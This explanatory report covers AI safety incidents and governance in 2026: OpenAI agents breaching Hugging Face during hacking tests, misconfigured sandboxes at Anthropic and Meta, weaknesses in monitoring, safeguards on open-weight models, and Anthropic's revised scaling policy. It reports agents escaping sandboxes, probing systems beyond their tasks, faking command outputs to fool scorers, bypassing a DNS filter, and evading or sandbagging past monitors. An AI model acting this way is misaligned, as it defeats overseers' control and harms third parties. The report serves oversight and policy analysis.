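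- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By the next day agents were on the internet again.

The breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, after another alarm on its own network.

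Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know in early July how significant the message board was.

The decision on 27 June was much more ordinary than the committee's vote in *AI 2027*. A hacking test produces signs of hacking, so an alarm during one is easy to dismiss as part of the test. The people who responded to the alarm probably did not think they were choosing between safety and speed.

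The account of which barriers failed comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but not how well the safeguards had worked. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because sandboxes had reset or runs had ended early. Greenblatt writes that agents had deliberately faked the result of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer.

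OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But agents had shown similar behaviour before. In May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task had tried to get onto the internet through the package server. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often as training went on. The training had sometimes rewarded this probing because it got the task done.

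### Sandboxes with the door left open

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had meant to isolate the models in a sandbox, but according to Charnock and colleagues, a configuration error gave the test machines live internet access, so the models did not have to break out. Monitoring also failed to detect the incidents at first.

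A similar mistake affected Meta. Charnock and colleagues cite an August NPR report that one of Meta's models reached the internet from a misconfigured sandbox during cybersecurity testing and compromised another company's systems.

Pinker's objection that capable engineers would test and limit a powerful AI fits the Anthropic and Meta cases less well than the OpenAI case. Anthropic and Meta were testing their models and had intended to limit them, but somebody got a setting wrong. Checking before each run whether the sandbox could reach the internet would probably have revealed the mistake. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which got out through flaws nobody knew about.

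Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute also documented 19 unwanted actions during cybersecurity tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project, from which it might have spread to other people's software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 actions, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 for most of the rest. These counts allow a fair comparison only if both models took the same tests equally often, but they show that such behaviour is not confined to one company's models or tests.

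### Repairs and pauses

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test completely the next day. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. To halt a model completely, a company has to know where every copy is, and six days later OpenAI found one more version still running.

The company then changed most of the measures around its agents. The table follows OpenAI's account.

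| Measure | OpenAI before July 2026 | OpenAI's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A separate environment for each run, with shared internal services | Virtual machines for risky code, and two independent layers of network controls |
| Permissions | Many runs used the same login for the package server | No shared login, and a short list of approved network destinations |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Mainly internal programming work | Reinforcement learning and tests of the strongest models as well; the goal is all work with tools |
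| Human review | On-call staff judged each alarm | Staff should pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| Halting a run | Staff could stop individual tests | Tools to stop every run of a given kind, still in development |
| Weights | Copies in the research environment | Restricted storage for the models involved |

The 30-minute rule may be the most useful change because staff now need a reason to let a test continue after one of the most severe alarms, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers. The agents found a general way to cheat at ExploitGym within about four hours, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough to matter, but an agent that needs only a few minutes would still finish before the people on call could respond.

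Some of these changes were already running when OpenAI described them in August, while others were still goals. OpenAI claims that the new monitors would have caught the incident, but its engineers already knew what to look for when they made that claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI does not plan to charge customers for it.

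OpenAI also slowed its training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it studied the behaviour of smaller ones. TechSpot complained that OpenAI had not said when the slowdown began or when it would return to its normal pace. The company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) partly answers this by reporting that the large run restarted on 28 August.

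Anthropic's pause seems to have been over, or nearly over, by the time it became public. In August, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. Anthropic described the pause as temporary.

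OpenAI had to stop again after an agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot on September 20th. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI ended that run, then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. The harm was trivial compared with July, but a network control had failed again, weeks after OpenAI had set out to strengthen such controls.

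That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. The release of GPT-6.2 in November suggests that the company was using its strongest models with tools again by then. OpenAI could have trained those models before the pause, so the release does not show when training restarted.

In the same month as the second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers have a safety case before they continue this kind of training. A safety case for the July tests would have had to argue that the sandbox would hold, that monitors covered the tests and that staff would stop a run if something went wrong. It could not have argued that the models were unable to break out, because the tests were meant to measure how good they were at hacking. Writing the safety case might well have exposed the missing monitors. It probably would not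 have revealed an unknown flaw in the package server, though it might have prompted someone to attack the server to look for one. A company that approves its own safety case can approve a weak one, so the proposal would be worth more if outsiders could check the argument.

### What monitoring and human review still miss

In March 2026 a METR employee with access to Anthropic's live systems spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring of its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and missed subagents, the helpers that an agent gives parts of its task. Another flaw made it easy for an agent's activity to appear to come from somewhere else, which made it much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this would have been hard to notice without inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

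Simple jailbreaks also reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack. Anthropic tested the separate monitors it uses for training against known ways of cheating, and they reliably caught about 90 per cent. When it let a model see the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite its cheating, about 40 per cent of the cheats dropped below the level that Anthropic treats as serious. The company considers this test unrealistically harsh, since a model in training would not normally see the monitor's reasoning. But the agents at OpenAI worked hard to find out how their scorer judged them, so the test does not seem far-fetched.

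Monitoring written reasoning works only while models write down what they are doing. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning, and also better at controlling what it writes. When OpenAI instructed it to deliberately do badly on a test, it could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be, though this does not mean that Astra hides its intentions when nobody tells it to.

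Developers can make this worse by accident. If training rewards a model for how its notes look, the model may learn to write notes that look good, regardless of what it then does. Because of a technical error, Anthropic partly based rewards on a model's notes in 8 per cent of training episodes. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a similar mistake at OpenAI, where the models that graded some training runs could see the notes. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. Both companies found and disclosed their mistakes.

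Developers also use further filters to reduce the number of alarms that people have to review, and these can discard a genuine alarm before anyone reads it. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively tested the stages where software summarises alarms and people review them. Anthropic has sometimes changed its filters without measuring whether they then missed more. During training, people review only some of what the monitors flag. Late review is a particular problem there, because the model may already have learned from the behaviour by the time someone decides it was harmful.

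Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside the companies all the time, with about the same access as the staff who assess risks. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every three months and be able to take serious problems to the board. Short visits are less useful because the systems change constantly, and the visits so far have been short. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the July incident but stayed for six. They could not question the model that had led the attack. They also had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run.

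Such visits can still lead to quick fixes. Anthropic fixed the problem with subagents less than a day after METR found it. METR's published account describes no formal procedure that METR could have used to escalate the matter if Anthropic had refused.

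## Models released with weights that anyone can change

A developer can suspend an account, repair a filter or halt a run only while it operates the model itself. Some developers instead publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented computers, and alter it. The best-known open-weight models include GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai, Kimi from Moonshot AI, and the DeepSeek models. OpenAI has also released some, under the name gpt-oss. Users can literally remove a safeguard from their own copy of these models without the developer finding out.

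### What the download leaves out

The file contains the model but not the account checks, classifiers, monitoring and suspensions, which all run on the developer's computers. A company that hosts an open model for customers can add its own filters, but someone who wants help with a crime will run a copy without them.

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its effects are included when the weights are released. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and this can undo the refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most a few hundred steps of further training (rounds of adjusting the weights) consistently undid earlier attempts to make such protections last. Protections can also be lost by accident. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest of them, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, and it quickly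 stopped working when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

A developer also cannot correct a mistake after release. When someone finds a jailbreak for a closed product, the company can block it for every user. An open model's developer can publish a better version, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it has no control over the copies people already have. When deciding whether to publish, the developer therefore has to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

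Open models have some safeguards before anyone alters them. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model at its release a month earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though the test did not check whether the answers were right. CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers left the built-in refusals in place.

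### Leaving the dangerous material out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact, so further training only has to remove the refusals. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a filtered one.

Their filter first searched each document for terms common in writing about biological threats. About 92 per cent of documents passed. A small classifier could then examine the rest and discard those that were actually about the dangerous subjects, using less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search flagged.

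The researchers tested the models on questions about biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer got 46 per cent of the standard multiple-choice questions right, so the researchers removed questions a model could guess. On the harder form of the test, where models did not see the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

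Then the researchers tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this as models with the best protections added after training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run that many could easily run more. They think good teaching material may be harder to obtain. The harmless test and text collection they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble.

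Filtering did not help when the researchers gave the model a passage that contained the answer. An agent with a search tool could find such a passage itself, though so could its user, in which case the model adds less. Circuit breaking did help against supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Models trained on text without abusive language do not reliably resist attempts to make them abusive, perhaps because abuse requires no specialised facts. If that explanation is right, filtering protects against some kinds of misuse but would do little about misalignment.

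In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and passages from training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger.

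They also examined the worry that a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model trained with only medical words filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A later experiment suggests that filtering is more fragile. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about a billion parameters on text without medical documents. They measured how much medical text each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

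| Safeguard in the largest model | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Leaving out medical documents | 100,000 |
| The same, plus "unlearning", which retrains the finished model to lose the subject | 150,000 |
| Leaving out medical words and passages | 230,000 |
| Leaving out medical documents, plus suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel. Suppression means adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at medical text. This made the safeguard last 20 times as long with little effect on general text, and the advantage grew with model size.

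The first row seems to contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* partly because the two studies define failure differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about the missing subject, while Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical prose, which it can probably do better after picking up the vocabulary and style. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were also small and had little medical knowledge, so the filtered models had less to catch up with. How long filtering would protect a large modern model is unclear and will depend on which abilities an attacker needs.

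Filtering is already the usual safeguard for models that work with genes and proteins instead of language. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include people, animals and plants), and ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that further training may restore the excluded abilities.

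Several large developers of language models have also mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked in 2025, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. The researchers in these language-model experiments did not try to remove hacking skills, which would probably be harder because much of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming.

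### How far open models lag behind

Open models are only months behind closed ones, and their missing safeguards would matter much less if the gap were ten years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used an index that combines many tests, and the gap in scores between open and closed models was similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months.

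In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4 to 7 months between leading open-weight models and the frontier in cyberattack ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short hacking tasks. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Built-in safeguards barely hindered the testers.

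These figures may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test. The cyber gap may also have stopped shrinking. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's own cyber index.

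Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how large the remaining difference can be. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, before Moonshot published the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models. It never gained full control of its target, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks. But it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The American models took the test with their outer filters off, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than their scores suggest, and may find a weaker model more useful if it does not refuse the work.

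The Decoder also suggests that the filters on closed models may have indirectly limited Kimi K3's hacking ability. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi on answers from one of Anthropic's models. If he is right, Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of those answers, so Kimi could not have learned it from them. This is speculation, but it would explain why Kimi does better on general tests than on cyberattacks.

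### What this means for safeguards on closed products

Suppose a company finds in January that its new closed model can carry out a dangerous cyberattack, and puts an excellent classifier around it. If the lag AISI measured holds, an open model with the same ability could appear between May and August, with no classifier. The company's classifier would still stop its own product from helping, but a determined attacker could use the open model.

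The filter has then provided a delay of four to seven months, and the value of that delay depends on how people use it. AISI calls the gap preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. OpenAI's search for flaws in Firefox is an example. But repairs take time to reach users. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but not yet installed on users' computers, for about $1,000 each. A few months may be enough to repair a good deal of software, but probably not to build much protection against a new pathogen.

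It is less clear whether open models have caught up with the biological abilities that led four companies to start relying on safeguards in 2025. CAISI rates GLM-5.2's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, after all four companies had announced this change. That makes it plausible that open models have caught up, but overall ability is not the same as skill with pathogens, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

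The lag is also an average of past releases and could change. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Developers might also decide not to publish the weights of their strongest models. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to withhold them.

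### The case for open release

Open weights have large, everyday benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and adapt it to its own work. AISI points out that the provider cannot later change or withdraw a model that a customer depends on. Open models are also often cheaper, for attackers as well as for other users. One long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

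Competition is another benefit. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Customers who can switch to them depend less on a few American companies.

Outsiders can also examine an open model in ways that no closed product allows. Karne found that monitors mostly catch what a model already refuses, using models and classifiers that anyone can download. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that other researchers could study how leaving out some training data changes a model's inner workings and behaviour.

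Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard everything, and cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. Whether open models help attackers or defenders more may depend on whether the defender has a security team, as Hugging Face does.

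Supporters of open release also argue that each new model has little marginal risk, meaning that it adds little to the help a criminal can already get. OpenAI checked this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Zhang reports that the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that existing open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Someone who wanted that help could already download it, but OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological risk.

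Marginal risk is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it works badly for a series of them. If every developer compares its model with the last one published, each increase in risk can look small while the total grows without anyone's approval. The result also depends on the baseline, since a new open model may add little risk compared with other open models but a great deal compared with closed products whose filters work.

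The French developer Mistral received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in July 2026. It objects that safety rankings are unfair to companies that publish their weights. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral says that business customers can build in the controls they need, and that having "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk.

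Mistral has a point about measures that give credit for monitoring users or suspending accounts, since a developer can do neither when other people run copies of its model. But openness alone does not explain its grade. Alibaba also publishes open models and avoided a failing grade, while xAI failed even though it runs Grok as a closed service. An open developer can still filter its training data, test for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. Mistral's argument about customers applies to a bank that wants a safe chatbot, but not to someone who downloads the model to avoid being monitored.

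## How promises to pause or hold back models changed

A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, and often can't fix a closed model's filter until somebody has got past it. Holding a model back avoids both problems. In 2023 Anthropic promised to hold models back whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026, but still delayed its next model nine months later.

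### Anthropic's promise before 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company later described it as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Because the commitment covered training as well as release, it could have stopped Anthropic from building a model even for its own use.

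Anthropic grouped the safeguards it required at each capability threshold into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

By 2025, a year before the rewrite, the promise also had its exception for careless rivals, so a close reader could have known that the company might not stop if a rival didn't.

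Anthropic had also been adjusting the details of its policy. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can copy and sustain themselves without human help into a checkpoint, which leads to more tests but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

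On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The company put ASL-3 into effect for the first time that month. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. The argument is reasonable for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard.

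### What version 3.0 dropped, moved and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now divides safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever other companies do and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, which at the time meant one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

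- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then have a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, and it will delay until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs.

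Neither rule applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive. That may be the most likely situation. *AI 2027* describes such a race, in which the committee keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either rule applies.

Anthropic's plans differ most clearly from its recommendations on AI that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not misuse it or steal its weights. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could do little with it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its red-teaming and publish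 reports. These are mostly activities rather than results, so Anthropic could complete all of them without meeting its own recommendations.

Anthropic retained a firmer promise for weapons that people already know how to make. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed.

Version 3.0 also added two kinds of publication. Anthropic sets goals and grades its own progress towards them in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If the explanation depends heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, as well as from the chief executive.

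The Roadmap goals are not binding, but Anthropic has, by its own assessment, met at least one of them early. In February it set a goal of finding, by January 2027, as many jailbreaks for its weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

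In an August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where neither of the two rules applied, and called this and the other changes mostly clarifications. Later that month it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The latest revision, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a published Risk Report, but allows fewer of its staff to see the full text.

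| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | When it lacks the required safeguards, with an exception for careless rivals | In two situations that depend on competitors | The same two; it would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Safeguards for the most dangerous future models | Required, but largely undefined | Recommended to the whole industry | Recommended to the whole industry |
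| Threshold for AI research | Two levels, starting with the work of a junior researcher | One level: two years of progress in one | One level: AI replaces all the company's researchers, or the pace of progress doubles |
| Staff who see the full Risk Report | No such report | All with regular clearance | At least 200 |

### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced version 3.0. One was that its tests were less decisive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. Its results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

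The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. But governments moved slowly, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which said that the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

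The last point is a fair warning about the old promise, because Anthropic had never defined most of ASL-4 and could have technically kept the promise by writing an undemanding definition. But the company had a third option besides a loose definition or no obligation. It could have kept the duty to stop and admitted that it might have to stop for a long time. Anthropic rejects this because a careless developer might then take the lead, while the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen.

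### How the thresholds moved

A company can also make a promise easier to keep by changing the threshold that triggers it. Anthropic has rewritten two of its thresholds since February, and each became stricter in some ways and looser in others.

One threshold concerns new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May 2026, the model has to contribute more. It must be able to replace one of the perhaps few hundred experts in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. But the weapon can be less destructive, with damage at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

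The change matters for judging recent models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi agreed. The decision seems clear if the threshold is whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. It is less clear under the February wording, "significantly help", although that wording also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19.

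The other threshold concerns AI research. In 2025 Anthropic had one level for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher and a higher one for models that dramatically sped up progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one. It covered part of the gap with a new threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, since sabotage had been one of Anthropic's main worries about models at the lower level.

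Since July, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress and AI research tools are plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

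This definition excludes a case that the February wording may have covered. Suppose AI tools double the speed of research, but a chip shortage would otherwise have halved the pace of progress. The overall pace stays the same, so the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue, and that the threshold is meant to identify the point where progress becomes self-reinforcing. A critic could answer that the company would depend just as heavily on its AI systems whether or not the overall pace increased.

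The word "expects" makes the definition stricter, and Anthropic's expectations for future models soon led it to tell investors, on 10 November, that it had reached the threshold. Eight days earlier, the same filing had warned only that the company might be approaching it, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a Gizmodo report.

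thezvi thinks Anthropic should also have counted Mythos 5.2. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a stronger internal model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. Nor does faster research necessarily mean that overall progress has doubled, which is what the July definition requires. But Anthropic set the threshold, rewrote it and then judged its own models against it, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to make the decision.

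### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of broken promises

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued for the rewrite. He thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake, and prefers ambitious goals that the company works towards but doesn't guarantee.

He argues in part that automatic pauses put pressure on the people who judge the tests. If finding a dangerous ability means the company must stop until it has a safeguard nobody can build, everyone involved has a reason to decide that the model lacks the ability. The pressure is worst when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in biology. Removing the automatic pause should make it easier to admit what a model can do.

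The November filing is some evidence for this. Anthropic declared that it had reached its most serious threshold days before it sold shares to the public, and it might have been much more reluctant to do so if the declaration had forced it to stop work. But the company also had a legal reason to be frank, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. And making it easier to declare a danger is less useful if the declaration changes little. Letting independent evaluators decide when a model has crossed a threshold would also reduce the pressure. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction with outside reviews, but its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final decision about the risk.

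The critics mostly object to how the change affected people who had trusted the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi gives Anthropic credit for saying in advance that it would not keep its commitments. But people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions, and thezvi expects the reversal to make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another's promises. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

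thezvi's second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time and much depends on what counts as a "strong argument". It also cites the forecaster Peter Wildeford. He argues that if Anthropic fails to follow the rules it recommends to everyone else, at least while it is ahead, voluntary self-government in AI has largely failed.

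Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and kept the right to revise it. That is a better defense against the charge that it was deceitful than against the charge that it was unreliable. A promise to stop is only useful if a company keeps it even when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic gave up its promise because it foresaw that situation. Other companies now have less reason to make such a promise or to believe one.

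### Whether version 3.0 removed a safeguard

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, observed that version 3.0 did not lower any existing safeguard. The policy supports this, since Anthropic still planned to keep its classifiers, access controls and security measures at least as strong as before. In the pharmacy example, the chain has withdrawn its promise that a pharmacist reviews every update, but the pharmacist is still at work. It was therefore wrong to say in February that Anthropic had switched off Claude's protections.

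But the old promise was mainly about future models, so February 2026 was too early to judge whether dropping it had weakened safeguards. November is a better test, because by then Anthropic believed it had reached the threshold for AI research.

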